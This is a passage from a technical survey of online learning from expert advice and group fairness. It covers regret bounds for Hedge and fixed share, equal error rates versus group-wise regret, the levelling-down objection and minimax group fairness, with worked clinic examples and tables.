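For the proof, let $r^*$ be the best expert's error rate, and suppose $m$ patients from group A are still to come. The next case is equally likely to be any of these $m$, so whatever weights the learner chooses, its expected loss is at least the lowest error rate of any expert on them. The $m$ cases are a random sample of the original $n$, so by the reasoning behind Hoeffding's inequality, this lowest rate is on average at most $\sqrt{\ln d/(2m)}$ below $r^*$. Summing this gap over $m=1,\dots,n$ gives at most $\sqrt{2n\ln d}$. The learner's expected error rate in group A is therefore at least $r^*-\sqrt{2\ln d/n}$, while in group B it was $r^*-\delta$.

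With two experts and 1,000 patients, the square-root term is 3.7 percentage points, about twice what a learner can gain by tracking which cases remain. With 100,000 patients, the term falls to 0.4 points. Group A comes second in this argument, so the learner has already seen every case once and may know exactly which cases the group contains, but it still can't do much better than the best expert.

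The converse also holds when each group has its own copy of the learner. The gap between two groups' error rates equals the difference between the copies' average regrets, so if each copy's average regret is always between $-u$ and $u$, the gap is at most $2u$. Separate copies of a no-regret learner therefore keep error rates nearly equal on all long sequences exactly when the learner can't beat the best expert by a fixed fraction.

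The size of the gap depends on how much the learner gains by following changes. Suppose the better expert in each half of group B's sequence is right about 60 per cent of patients and the other expert is right about the rest. Both experts have an overall error rate of 50 per cent, and the lowest error rate a learner can expect from following the change is 40 per cent. If the learner does no worse than the best expert in group A, the gap can't be much more than ten points. With 100,000 patients in each group, the bound for well-tuned fixed share guarantees an average gap of at least 8.5 points. With 1,000 patients in each group, it guarantees no gap, because the learner might take too long to find the better expert.

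Frequent changes also reduce the gap. At the settings used above, fixed share has a loss of about 13 each time the perfect expert becomes useless and the other becomes perfect. If this happened every 100 patients in group B, the error rate in that group would be about 12 per cent instead of 1.6 per cent, and the gap would be about 38 points.

With more experts, the gap can be much wider than 50 points. Suppose there are ten experts, exactly one of them is right about each patient, and each is right equally often, so every expert has an error rate of 90 per cent. If group B's patients come in ten blocks, with a different expert right throughout each block, a learner that can follow nine changes has an error rate close to zero in a long run. In group A, where the same patients come in random order, any learner has an error rate close to 90 per cent.

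In *Guessing cards with complete feedback*, Ottolini and Steinerberger (2022) studied the corresponding card game, which people have used to test claims of extrasensory perception. They proved that for a deck with many types of card and many copies of each, the best strategy is only slightly better than naming the same type every time.

### What the learner has to give up

Blum and colleagues conclude that the learner should be "good but not too good". A fair learner can still match the best expert. Separate copies of Hedge are no-regret learners, so in a long run their error rate is practically the same as the best expert's, but they lose the chance of doing better than that expert.

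We can call this sacrifice *slack*, the number of errors the learner could have avoided by following changes. In the example with shuffled patients, separate copies of Hedge make about as many errors as fixed share in group A and about 485 more in group B. The slack is therefore about 485 errors, although Hedge's regret is only about half an error in group B and four or five in group A. Group A gains almost nothing from the sacrifice, so it is debatable whether the gap had harmed anybody.

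Slack in this sense differs from the factor $1+\varepsilon$ in approximate regret. That factor doesn't make error rates equal, since fixed share satisfies the approximate-regret bound in both groups of the example and still has unequal error rates.

Slack does no harm if the best expert never changes, but it can do serious harm when conditions change. According to *Dynamic Environment Responsive Online Meta-Learning with Fairness Awareness* (2024), low regret against a fixed benchmark doesn't imply good performance in a changing environment, because the benchmark may perform badly there. In the example, the best expert is wrong half the time, so a clinic that matches it treats both groups equally but is no more accurate than a coin toss.

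### Whether such sequences are typical

The theorem proves that some sequences produce a large gap, but not that real data do. A gap arises this way only if the best expert changes in one group while the same kinds of cases in the other group are so mixed that there is no change to follow. Each expert must also finish with about the same error rate in both groups, though the rates need not be equal. If coin tosses decided the cases in group A, each expert's error rate over 1,000 patients would typically differ from 50 per cent by one or two points, and fixed share's gap would still be close to 50 points.

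Conditions can plausibly change in one group but not another. In *Unveiling Group-Specific Distributed Concept Drift*, Salazar, Gama and colleagues (2024) describe a new drug that causes side effects mainly in older patients, which changes the pattern of disease in that group alone. They also describe a lender that begins to receive applications from communities with little previous access to credit. These cases are illustrations, and for their experiments they created the changes artificially, for example by swapping the labels on some images of handwritten digits.

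Salazar and colleagues also found that following changes can make accuracy more equal across groups. They studied federated learning, in which many organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. In one test on the digits, the smaller group was a tenth the size of the larger, and only the smaller group's labels changed. With an ordinary shared model, the worse-served group's accuracy was on average 84 per cent of the other group's. They then used a method that tracks each group's loss separately and starts a new model when either loss jumps. The ratio rose to 92 per cent, while overall accuracy fell only from 95 to 94 per cent.

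This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes that every expert is fair in isolation, meaning that it performs equally well on both groups over the whole run. Under that assumption, following changes can create a gap where none existed. The models here were not fair in isolation. A model trained on the old labels was still right about the larger group but wrong about some images from the smaller one, so replacing it helped the smaller group and following changes may close the gap in such cases.

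### The reviewers' objections

Three reviewers assessed the 2018 paper by Blum and colleagues for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One thought the paper made a strong assumption that every expert is fair. This reviewer accepted the assumption in the impossibility results but did not find the positive results useful in practice. Another complained that the paper had no real-world example that fitted its setting, and doubted that equal error rates were realistic or even fair in many real situations. The third wanted a case study to explain why anyone would choose equal error rates, regretted the lack of experiments on real data, and rated the paper only marginally above the acceptance threshold.

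Blum and colleagues answer some of these points in the published paper. They argue that assuming fair experts makes an impossibility result stronger, which is a good defence of the theorem about learners that follow changes. They also suggest that somebody may have vetted each predictor for discrimination before the learner combines them. But they acknowledge that their positive result doesn't cover experts that aren't even roughly fair. They use speech recognition and college admissions to illustrate where equal error rates are and aren't suitable, but they don't provide a worked case or any experiments.

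In later experiments, Sun and colleagues measured the gap in overall error rates for their five classifiers and for separate copies of multiplicative weights, in addition to the gaps in false positive and false negative rates given earlier.

| Dataset | Gap for the five classifiers | Gap for separate copies |
|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 5.8 to 6.2 points | 7.4 points |
| COMPAS | 1.0 to 1.9 points | 1.6 points |
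| German credit | 9.0 to 28.0 points | 9.3 points |

The separate copies added little to the inequality the classifiers already had, as the theory predicts for experts that are only roughly fair. But the results support the reviewer who thought fairness in isolation was a strong assumption, because even the two fairest classifiers on the credit data had error rates that differed by nine points between groups.

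These experiments can't show whether learners that follow changes cause gaps in error rates in practice. Sun and colleagues did not test such a learner, and they shuffled the people, which leaves hardly any change to follow. On the income data, with five experts and about 3,600 people in the smaller group, the bound for shuffled cases implies that no learner could be expected to beat the best expert by more than three points in either group. A useful test would need data in their original order, with the date and group recorded for each person.

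Guzmán and colleagues object to a different part of the set-up. It judges each expert only at the end of the run. If the two groups in the shuffled example arrive at the same pace, then after 500 patients from each, expert 1 has made no errors in group B and about 250 in group A. Most people would call this expert unfair at that point, but by the end of the run it counts as perfectly fair. Guzmán and colleagues would prefer to require equal error rates throughout the run, which would exclude both the shuffled example and the theorem's three phases. They concede that exact equality at every moment may be impossible and suggest requiring approximate equality instead.

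## Which learners never beat the best expert by much, 2021

Separate copies of a no-regret learner keep error rates nearly equal on all long sequences only if the learner can't do much better than the best single expert. Gofer and Mansour's work shows that Hedge with a fixed learning rate never beats the best expert, but a fixed rate is hard to choose in practice. A clinic could base the rate on the largest gap it will accept, but then the guaranteed gap never shrinks to zero, however many patients arrive. To bring the gap towards zero, the clinic has to fit the rate to each group's size, so it must know roughly how many patients to expect from each group. Suppose it has ten experts, expects a million patients from one group and sets the rate at $\sqrt{\ln(10)/10^6}$, about 0.0015. If only 1,000 patients come, the bound allows more than 1,500 extra errors, so it guarantees nothing for that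 group.

In 2021, Guzmán and colleagues removed this limitation. They proved that, for a large family of learners whose settings change over time, regret can fall below zero only by about as much as it can rise above zero. Regret per round therefore still approaches zero.

### How far regret can fall

The result covers the regularized leader-following methods described earlier, but now the penalty can change from round to round, and the changes can depend on past losses. Write $L^t$ for the list of the experts' total losses after round $t$, and $R_t$ for the penalty at that point. The learner's next weights are the $p$ that minimises

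$$p\cdot L^t+R_t(p).$$

Suppose the penalty on the weights that the learner has just used rises by at most $a_t$ in round $t$, so that $R_t(p^t)\le R_{t-1}(p^t)+a_t$. Then

$$\mathrm{Reg}_T\;\ge\;\min_p R_T(p)-\min_p R_0(p)-\sum_{t=1}^T a_t .$$

The proof follows the difference between the learner's own total loss $\hat L^t$ and the minimum it has just computed:

$$Q_t=\hat L^t-\min_p\left[p\cdot L^t+R_t(p)\right].$$

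In round $t$ the learner's total rises by its loss, $p^t\cdot\ell^t$. The minimum rises by at most $p^t\cdot\ell^t+a_t$, because $p^t$ achieved the old minimum and is still available. So $Q_t$ falls by at most $a_t$ in each round, starting from $-\min R_0$. At the end, any weighted average of the experts' totals is at least the best expert's total, so $Q_T$ is at most $\mathrm{Reg}_T-\min R_T$. Combining these facts gives the bound.

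If the penalty never changes, every $a_t$ is zero and the two minima cancel. Regret is then never negative, as before.

### Learning rates that fall over time

Hedge's penalty is $\frac{1}{\eta_t}\sum_f p_f\ln p_f$. The sum ranges from $-\ln d$, when all experts have equal weight, to zero, when one expert has all the weight. Since it is never positive, lowering the learning rate can only lower the penalty, so we can take $a_t=0$. This leaves

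$$\mathrm{Reg}_T\ge-\ln d\left(\frac1{\eta_T}-\frac1{\eta_0}\right).$$

A standard choice that doesn't require the number of rounds is $\eta_t=2\sqrt{\ln(d)/(t+1)}$. With a known upper bound for this rate, Guzmán and colleagues obtain

$$-\tfrac12\sqrt{T\ln d}\;\le\;\mathrm{Reg}_T\;\le\;\sqrt{T\ln d}.$$

For ten experts and 10,000 patients, the learner makes at most 76 fewer errors than the best expert and at most 152 more. For a million patients, these limits are 0.08 and 0.15 per cent of all patients.

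In the earlier example, where the right expert changes after 500 of 1,000 patients, a falling rate lets Hedge do slightly better than the best expert. At a fixed rate, Hedge gives up in the second half everything it saved in the first. At a falling rate, the same lead gives expert 1 less weight in the second half than in the first, so Hedge gives up a little less. Its total loss is about 488.5, compared with 500 for each expert and 15.8 for fixed share. Its regret of −11.5 is close to the lowest possible value for this run, −12.8. On longer sequences of the same kind, regret stays within two errors of the lowest possible value.

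Guzmán and colleagues identified the exact best case for a learner with two experts and a similar learning rate, $1/\sqrt t$, when the number of rounds $T$ is even and at least 16. In this case, one expert is right until just before the middle, both are right for two rounds, and the other is right from then on. Even with this complete switch between experts, the learner's gain over the best expert grows only with $\sqrt T$.

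The learner has to apply each new rate to the experts' whole records. A programmer might instead keep the old weights and multiply them by a factor based on the current rate, but this is equivalent to Hedge only if the rate is fixed. If the rate falls, early errors permanently count for more than later ones, and Guzmán and colleagues note that this incremental version can have regret proportional to $T$. Suppose expert 1 is right about the first 250 patients and expert 2 about the next 750. Hedge with the falling rate makes about 252 errors, while the incremental version makes about 705 because it gives expert 1 more weight until around patient 955.

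Another common way to handle an unknown number of rounds is the *doubling trick*, which runs a fixed-rate learner for a guessed number of rounds. It then doubles the guess and restarts the learner with equal weights. This keeps regret from rising too far, but Guzmán and colleagues point out that the restarts can also make regret negative by an amount proportional to $T$. Suppose the periods last 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 rounds, and expert 1 is always right and expert 2 always wrong until the last period, when they swap. With a rate of $\sqrt{8\ln(2)/n}$ in a period of $n$ rounds, the restarted Hedge makes about 25 errors and the better expert makes 511. The last restart erases expert 1's lead just as the experts swap, so it has the same effect as switching to a learner that follows changes.

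### Other kinds of adaptation

Some learners set their rate by the best expert's loss so far, $L^*$, instead of the number of rounds. They have less regret when at least one expert is very accurate. For one such version of Hedge, Guzmán and colleagues show that the learner's loss can be below the best expert's by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{L^*\ln d}{2}}-4\ln d ,$$

or by nothing at all if this is negative. With ten experts, the best of which makes 200 errors, the learner can make at most about six fewer.

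Another learner is modelled on AdaGrad, a method for training machine learning models that adjusts its step size separately for each parameter. In the expert problem, its penalty on each expert's squared weight rises as that expert's losses accumulate, so the floor now comes from the terms $a_t$. For right-or-wrong predictions, the floor is $-\frac12\sum_f\sqrt{L_f}$, where $L_f$ is the number of errors expert $f$ makes. Ten experts with 2,500 errors each give a floor of −250, and the matching upper bound is about 500.

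Each of these learners adapts to the length of the run, the best expert's accuracy or the size of each expert's losses, and all remain suitable for running as separate copies. Guzmán and colleagues conclude that equal error rates are compatible with many more online learners than the 2018 result covered, but not with those that have low shifting regret.

### How many people each group needs

With fair experts, the gap between two groups' error rates equals the difference between the learner's average regrets on them. Let $T_0$ be the size of the smallest group. If each copy of Hedge has a fixed rate suited to its group's size, average regret in every group is between zero and $\sqrt{\ln(d)/T_0}$, so the gap is at most

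$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln d}{T_0}} .$$

With a decreasing rate, average regret can also fall to half that amount below zero, so the gap is at most

$$\frac32\sqrt{\frac{\ln d}{T_0}} ,$$

and nobody needs to know the groups' sizes. Each copy must count only its own group's patients when it lowers its rate.

For ten experts and a gap of at most five percentage points, the smallest group needs about 920 people if the learner uses a fixed rate and 2,070 if it uses a decreasing one. The 2018 proof requires about 33,000. If one group makes up 10 per cent of a clinic's patients, the guarantee with a decreasing rate applies after about 20,700 patients instead of 330,000. The learner is almost the same, so most of this improvement comes from sharper bounds. The best fixed rate would halve the figure of 920, but only if the clinic knew the group's size.

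More recent work allows a floor of exactly zero without knowing the size. Anagnostides and Zheng (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion and the Complexity of Information-Value-Free Equilibria*, studied *regret matching*, a method from 2000 that has no learning rate. For each expert $f$, let $r_f$ be the learner's total loss so far minus the expert's. Regret matching gives weight only to experts with positive $r_f$, in proportion to $r_f$. If there are none, it follows the expert with the highest $r_f$, splitting the weight equally if there is a tie.

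This tie-breaking rule keeps regret from becoming negative. Suppose the highest $r_f$ is at least zero before a round, as it is at the start. The learner then gives weight only to experts with $r_f\ge0$, so the weighted average of the $r_f$ is at least zero. During the round, each $r_f$ changes by the learner's loss minus that expert's loss. The weighted average of these changes is zero, because the learner's loss is the weighted average of the experts' losses. With the same weights, the average of the $r_f$ therefore stays the same, so the highest $r_f$ is still at least zero.

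Anagnostides and Zheng also prove that average regret is at most $\sqrt{d/T}$, so separate copies of regret matching keep the gap below $\sqrt{d/T_0}$. This bound grows with $\sqrt d$ instead of $\sqrt{\ln d}$, so it is much worse when there are many experts. The table shows how many people the smallest group must have for a gap of at most five points.

| | 2 experts | 10 experts | 1,000 experts |
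|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights, 2018 proof | 9,980 | 33,200 | 99,500 |
| Hedge, fixed rate, group sizes known | 280 | 920 | 2,760 |
| Hedge, decreasing rate | 620 | 2,070 | 6,220 |
| Regret matching | 800 | 4,000 | 400,000 |

### Equality at every moment

Guzmán and colleagues prefer to require each expert to have equal error rates across groups after every round, so that an expert whose errors on one group all come early doesn't count as fair. The lower bound for Hedge with a decreasing rate also holds after every round, so under this requirement the learner's gap never exceeds $\frac32\sqrt{\ln(d)/T_0}$, where $T_0$ is the size of the smallest group so far. A fixed rate chosen for the whole run doesn't give this guarantee, because its upper bound is too weak early on.

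Requiring the groups' error rates to be exactly equal at every moment is too strict, because when predictions are simply right or wrong, only experts that are always right or always wrong can meet the requirement. When someone from group A arrives, group B's error rate stays the same, so group A's must as well. But if an expert's error rate is strictly between 0 and 100 per cent, one more success or failure always changes it.

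The requirement therefore has to be approximate. If each expert's error rates in two groups differ by at most $\kappa$ at some moment, the learner's differ by at most $\kappa+\frac32\sqrt{\ln(d)/T_0}$. Guzmán and colleagues suggest a tolerance that shrinks over time. A tolerance proportional to $1/\sqrt{T_0}$ would suit experts whose errors are independent, since the difference between their error rates in the two groups typically shrinks at that rate. The second term in the learner's bound shrinks equally fast.

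Checking experts throughout the run rules out the sequences with one long switch that made fixed share unfair, but fixed share can still be unfair if the best expert changes repeatedly. Suppose that in group B, two experts take turns being right for 100 patients each, while the same cases arrive in random order in group A. After 5,000 patients from each group, both experts' error rates are within one percentage point of 50 per cent in group B and usually within two in group A, and they get closer to 50 per cent as the run continues. Fixed share, with the settings used earlier, has an error rate of about 13 per cent in group B and just over 50 per cent in group A. Separate copies of Hedge with a decreasing learning rate have nearly equal error rates on the same patients.

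### A shortcut that removes the floor

*Linearizing* the losses, a common programming shortcut, can also remove the floor. A regularized leader-following method minimises a sum over all past losses, which takes longer each round when the loss functions are complicated. Linearizing replaces each past loss function with its tangent at the learner's prediction, so the learner only has to store the sum of the slopes.

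A convex curve lies on or above its tangents, so linearized regret, which is measured on those tangents, is at least as large as true regret. An upper bound on linearized regret therefore also applies to true regret, but a lower bound might not.

In an example from Guzmán and colleagues, the learner forecasts the probability $p$ that the next outcome will be 1, and loses $\frac12(p-y)^2$ when the outcome is $y$. The first half of the outcomes are zeros and the second half are ones. The best constant forecast is 1/2, which loses 1/8 per round, or $T/8$ over $T$ rounds.

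A learner that uses the true losses with a negligible penalty forecasts the share of ones so far. It loses nothing in the first half, but its forecast takes the whole second half to climb from 0 to 1/2. Its total loss there is about $T/8$, so its regret is close to zero.

The linearized learner in the example uses Hedge's penalty and a rate of $1/\sqrt t$. Each slope is the forecast minus the outcome. In the first half the forecasts are soon nearly right, so the slopes are small and their total grows slowly. After the change each slope is close to −1, and the total reverses quickly. The proof shows that the forecast drops below 1/16 after a number of rounds that doesn't depend on $T$, and that after the change it takes at most about $T/8$ rounds to exceed 3/4. In the remaining rounds it does better than a constant forecast of 1/2. Adding up the gains and losses gives regret of at most about

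$$-\frac{3T}{64},$$

or −47 per thousand rounds. This calculation is deliberately crude. The time the learner needs to switch becomes negligible compared with $T$, so regret approaches $-T/8$ in a long run.

If a second group had the same outcomes in random order, its copy of this learner would lose about 1/8 per round, while the first group's average loss would approach zero. A developer who linearized the losses to save computing time could cause this gap without noticing any problem in the usual regret guarantee.

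This problem can arise when a clinic blends the experts' probabilities into one forecast and scores that forecast with a curved loss such as squared error. It doesn't affect learners whose loss is the weighted average of the experts' losses, as in the 2018 theorems, because that loss is already linear in the weights, so linearizing changes nothing.

### Stronger guarantees that are incompatible with a floor

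You can't tell from a method's name whether it has a floor, because later researchers have modified leader-following methods to follow changes. *Dynamic regret*, which generalises shifting regret, compares the learner with a benchmark that may move over time. *Parameter-free Mirror Descent* (2022) argues that methods based on summed slopes have poor dynamic regret because they resist changing direction too strongly. Its remedy pulls the learner slightly back towards its starting point in each round, much as the sharing step in fixed share pulls the weights back towards equality.

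The learner in *On the Dynamic Regret of Following the Regularized Leader* (Mhaisen and Iosifidis, 2025) still follows the leader but discards part of its record. When its choice reaches the edge of the allowed range, it can replace the accumulated total with a smaller one that leads to the same choice. In the expert problem, an expert's lead would stop growing once that expert has all the weight. When conditions change, the learner has only a small lead to reverse, so it can switch quickly and beat the best single expert. The 2021 floor doesn't apply because the learner no longer minimises over its full record.

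Keeping *swap regret* low conflicts with a floor, as following a changing best expert does. Swap regret measures how much the learner would have gained by consistently replacing some experts with others, such as using expert 5 whenever it used expert 3. Low swap regret is a stronger guarantee than low ordinary regret, and some economists want pricing algorithms to have it because regulators could check it afterwards. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) show in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* that a learner can't guarantee both vanishing swap regret and non-negative ordinary regret. They note that the 2018 method for equal error rates would therefore fail if its users also demanded low swap regret. The conflict requires at least three experts. With two, swap regret is at most twice ordinary regret when ordinary regret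 is positive, and is zero otherwise, so Hedge satisfies both requirements.

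## Predicting each group well instead of equally, 2019 to 2026

In the example with shuffled patients, a clinic that wanted equal error rates had to replace fixed share with Hedge. The change added about 485 wrong diagnoses per thousand patients in group B and barely helped group A. Critics call this *levelling down*, which means achieving equality by making one group worse off without making any other better off.

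### The objection to levelling down

In *Equality or priority*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1991) argued against the view that inequality is bad in itself. If it were, a world where everyone is equally badly off would be better in at least one respect than a world where some people are better off, and most people find that unacceptable. Opponents of equality had long made this argument, but Temkin, in *Egalitarianism Defended*, credits Parfit with naming it the "levelling down objection". Parfit's alternative is the *priority view*, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. A clinic that accepted this view would first look for ways to help group A, but if it found none, it would still use the better learner for group B.

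Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that their field levels down by default, because most of its fairness measures depend only on the gap between groups. They ran tutorial code from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and both narrowed the gap partly by lowering the better-served group's rate. Sometimes another group can't be helped without such a loss, but readers can't tell whether that is so from a report that gives only the size of the gap. In the clinic's case, the loss wasn't needed to help group A, because no learner using these two experts could do much better there.

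Courts have sometimes accepted levelling down. In *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971), the US Supreme Court let the city of Jackson, Mississippi, close all its public swimming pools instead of integrating them. In *Cazares v. Barber*, a student won a case over being refused entry to the National Honor Society because of pregnancy, marital status and living situation. The school district then cancelled the ceremony and left the programme. Mittelstadt and colleagues object that such remedies can express disregard for the people who complained, which adds to the original injury. Patients at a clinic that preferred Hedge to fixed share would still receive the wrong diagnoses, even though the clinic would have no such motive.

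They propose *minimum rate constraints*. For example, a cancer screening system might have to detect at least a set share of cancers in every group, with no penalty for detecting more in some groups.

### Reasons to want equality anyway

In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin argues that egalitarians can answer the objection without giving up or seriously revising their view. Most of them also value well-being, so they can accept that levelling down makes things better in one respect but worse overall. This reply defends equality as a value, but someone who accepts it would probably still choose fixed share for the clinic.

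Other reasons for equality concern the consequences of inequality. Some egalitarians, as Mittelstadt and colleagues recount, object to inequality because it encourages arrogance among the better off and servility or envy among the worse off. If a clinic's diagnoses were nearly perfect for one district and no better than chance for another, people might well stop trusting it, even if nobody had intended the difference. Inaccuracy can also disadvantage a group when people compete. If a college has a fixed number of places and recognises talent more reliably in one group, talented applicants from the other group may lose places to applicants from the first. A clinic that must keep error rates equal also has a reason to look for better experts for group A.

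Parfit's objection also doesn't apply to people who object to how an inequality came about. Blum and colleagues, for example, objected to experimenting on one group of patients for another's benefit. That is a good argument against a shared learner like the one in the four-phase example, where group A benefited from what the learner learned through its errors on group B. Separate copies of Hedge redistributed those errors between the groups instead of levelling down.

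But once each group has its own learner, no group's outcomes affect another group's predictions, whether the learners run Hedge or fixed share. The argument about experimentation is therefore a reason to separate the learners, but not to make them less accurate.

### Group-wise regret

Blum and Lykouris, who helped prove the 2018 theorems, soon proposed a different goal. In *Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts* (2019), they argue that what groups often care about is "not being treated equally but rather being treated well". A student wants a place in an honours class only if they can succeed there, and a patient wants a drug only if it will help, so the groups and the decision-maker both want accurate predictions. They write that it would be absurd for a clinic to treat a majority worse on purpose because it lacks the data to treat a minority well.

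In their definition, a rule is unfair to a group if some other available rule would do significantly better for that group. The corresponding measure is *group-wise regret*:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(g)=\sum_{t:\,g\in\mathcal G_t}\hat\ell^t-\min_{f\in\mathcal F(g)}\sum_{t:\,g\in\mathcal G_t}\ell_f^t .$$

Here $\mathcal G_t$ is the set of groups person $t$ belongs to, $\hat\ell^t$ is the learner's loss, and $\mathcal F(g)$ is the set of experts available for group $g$. The best expert may differ between groups, and the experts no longer have to be fair. In every group, average regret must approach zero or fall below it as the group grows.

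Groups may also overlap. A 70-year-old woman belongs to the group of women and to the group of people over 65, so the clinic can't run one learner per group. It could run one for each combination of groups, but ten overlapping groups can split a single group into 512 combinations, and each combination's learner would have to learn from scratch.

Blum and Lykouris instead use *sleeping experts*, which make predictions in some rounds and abstain in others. They copy each expert for each group, and this copy predicts only when a member of the group arrives. Other copies predict in every round to protect overall accuracy. When the woman of 70 arrives, the learner divides its weight among the copies for women, for people over 65 and for everyone.

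A simple learner of this kind starts with a weight of $1/N$ on each of the $N$ copies and handles each person as follows.

1. It uses the awake copies' weights, scaled to add up to 1, as its probabilities.
2. It multiplies each awake copy's weight by $e^{-\eta\ell}$, where $\ell$ is that copy's loss.
3. It rescales the awake copies' weights so that their total is the same as before.

Copies that are asleep keep their weights, so the total over all copies is always 1. The inequality from the proof for fixed share applies to every awake copy, and no copy's weight can grow by more than a factor of $N$ over the whole run. Adding up the $T(g)$ rounds in which group $g$'s copies are awake gives

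$$\mathrm{Reg}(g)\le\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta\,T(g)}{8}.$$

With ten experts and ten groups there are 110 copies, counting the ten that are always awake. For a group of 10,000 people, the best learning rate limits regret to about 153 errors, or 1.5 per cent. At the same rate, the limit for a group of 1,000 is about 84 errors, or 8.4 per cent, because one rate can't suit groups of very different sizes. AdaNormalHedge, which Luo and Schapire published in 2015, has no learning rate and avoids this problem. With it, regret in every group is at most a constant times

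$$\sqrt{T(g)\cdot\log N}.$$

A separate learner for each combination of groups would have a bound about sixteen times as large in this example.

Blum and Lykouris also cover the case where a learner sees outcomes only for the people it accepts, as a lender does. Their learner chooses some people at random to observe their outcomes, and each choice adds one unit to its loss. No method in this model can guarantee regret below the order of $T(g)^{2/3}$, and none of their three methods quite reaches that. The first has a bound that grows exponentially with the number of groups, the second has one that depends on the size of the whole population, and the third has one that grows like $T(g)^{3/4}$.

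### The learner from 2018 passes

Separate copies of fixed share can't keep error rates equal, but with suitable settings they satisfy the new requirement, because low shifting regret implies low ordinary regret. In the shuffled example, fixed share helps group B without hurting group A. Its regret in group B is about −484, which is acceptable because the requirement sets no lower limit on a group's regret. A shared copy of Hedge fails the requirement in the four-phase example, where it serves one group at another's expense and its regret in group B is about 987 on 2,000 people.

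The test is less helpful to a group for which every expert is poor. A learner that combined the nine speech recognisers described earlier could pass the test despite a gap of nearly six percentage points between Black and white speakers. This is partly remedied by letting anyone who finds a better rule for a group add it during the run. The learner treats the new rule as an expert that was asleep until then, and the guarantee applies from that point on.

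### When a group gains by hiding an expert

Blum and Lykouris also consider groups that can choose which experts to offer. Low group-wise regret means that no group would gain much by leaving to set up, for example, its own lending agency with the same rules. But a group may still gain by staying and withholding a good rule.

Suppose a clinic's patients alternate between children and adults. One general rule is wrong about every child and right about every adult. A rule for children has an error rate of 20 per cent, and so does another rule proposed for all patients.

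If the group of all patients hides its own rule, AdaNormalHedge learns to use the children's rule for children. For adults only the general rule is awake, so the learner uses it and makes no errors on them. In the long run it makes about 100 errors per 1,000 patients. If the group reveals its rule, the learner makes at least 150. This is because AdaNormalHedge keeps one record for each expert, and the general rule's errors on children reduce its weight to zero. The learner then uses the general rule for adults at most half the time, although it is always right about them.

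Separate copies of multiplicative weights for children and adults don't have this problem, because the adults' copy soon follows the general rule, which is perfect for adults. In general, if each combination of groups has its own copy, that copy makes at most slightly more errors than its best expert. Hiding experts can't make the best available expert any better, and multiplicative weights never does better than that expert, so hiding experts can reduce a group's errors by at most the copy's small regret.

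The proof needs both upper and lower bounds on the learner's loss, so the lower bound on regret is useful again, for a different purpose. This lower bound has to hold only within each period at a fixed learning rate, so the learner may restart from time to time, which it could not do when the goal was equal error rates.

The drawback is again that the number of copies can double with each additional group. Blum and Lykouris left open whether an efficient learner can both have low group-wise regret and give groups no reason to hide experts.

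### Overlapping groups with conflicting aims

Low group-wise regret is achievable for error rates because a wrong prediction counts as one error in every group the person belongs to. Blum and Lykouris show that it can be impossible when performance in each group is instead measured by the average of its false positive and false negative rates, even if all the data are available in advance.

In their example, two groups share a fifth of their members. With 100 people in each group, the numbers are as follows.

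| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Only in group A | 80 | 0 |
| In both groups | 10 | 10 |
| Only in group B | 0 | 80 |

Nothing distinguishes the positive people in the overlap from the negative ones. The best rule for group A predicts positive for the 80 people who are only in that group and negative for the overlap. It has no false positives in group A and misses 10 of the 90 positive people there, so its false positive and false negative rates average 1/18, or 5.6 per cent. The best rule for group B predicts negative for the 80 people who are only in that group and positive for the overlap, and its average error rate in group B is also 1/18.

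A combined rule must choose some probability $p$ of predicting positive in the overlap. Even if it is right about everyone else, the averages are

$$\text{group A: }\frac{1+8p}{18},\qquad\text{group B: }\frac{9-8p}{18}.$$

The two groups' averages add up to 10/18, so at least one of them is 5/18 (about 28 per cent) or more. Blum and Lykouris use the simpler bound of 1/4.

A false positive in the overlap affects one of ten negative people in group A but one of 90 in group B, so it raises group A's false positive rate nine times as much. There is no conflict with ordinary error rates, because the rule is wrong about ten people in the overlap on average whatever $p$ is, so both groups have an error rate of 10 per cent.

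### Making the worst group as well off as possible

Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, studied another alternative to equality, which minimises the error rate of the worst-served group. For a model $h$ with error rate $\epsilon_k(h)$ in group $k$, the aim is

$$\min_h\,\max_k\,\epsilon_k(h),$$

where $h$ may choose among several models at random.

No group has a higher error rate under the minimax criterion than under equal error rates. Suppose the best way of equalising gives every group an error rate of $r$. The minimax solution makes the worst group's rate as low as possible, so that rate is at most $r$, and so is every other group's. If a group's minimax rate is strictly below $r$, equalising raises that group's rate and lowers no other group's.

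Of the speech recognisers, the minimax choice is the one with the lowest word error rate for Black speakers, the worst-served group. Equalising the two groups' error rates at that level would mean deliberately getting more of white speakers' words wrong.

To find the minimax model, Diana and colleagues train a series of models. Each one minimises a weighted sum of the groups' error rates, and after each one the algorithm multiplies a group's weight by $e^{\eta\epsilon_k}$. This is Hedge with groups in place of experts and the sign reversed, so that weight moves towards the groups with the most errors. A random choice among all the models is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible result after

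$$\frac{\ln K}{2\epsilon^2}$$

rounds, where $K$ is the number of groups. For two groups and a tolerance of one percentage point, that is about 3,500 rounds.

The proof assumes that each round finds the best model for its weights. Finding that model is practical for linear regression but usually not for yes-or-no classification. The method needs data on group membership during training but not when it makes predictions, which is an advantage where the law forbids using group membership in decisions. It also allows groups to overlap.

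Several models may be equally good for the worst group. In the clinic's shuffled example, Hedge and fixed share are nearly tied, because neither can bring group A's error rate much below 50 per cent. Diana and colleagues also offer a relaxed version, which minimises overall error while keeping every group's error rate below a chosen limit. With a limit slightly above 50 per cent, it would favour fixed share here. The relaxed version's guarantee is much weaker. With two groups and a tolerance of ten percentage points, the proof requires about 270,000 rounds, compared with 35 for the basic version. It also works for false negative rates, where the basic criterion is useless because a model that always predicts positive has no false negatives.

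Minimizing the highest group error rate can increase another group's error more than a requirement of low group-wise regret would allow. If a single model has to serve everyone, the minimax approach may raise one group's error rate from 5 to 10 per cent to lower another's from 20 to 19. Requiring low group-wise regret would rule this out if one of the experts had a 5 per cent error rate in the first group.

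### More experts, more groups and faster learning

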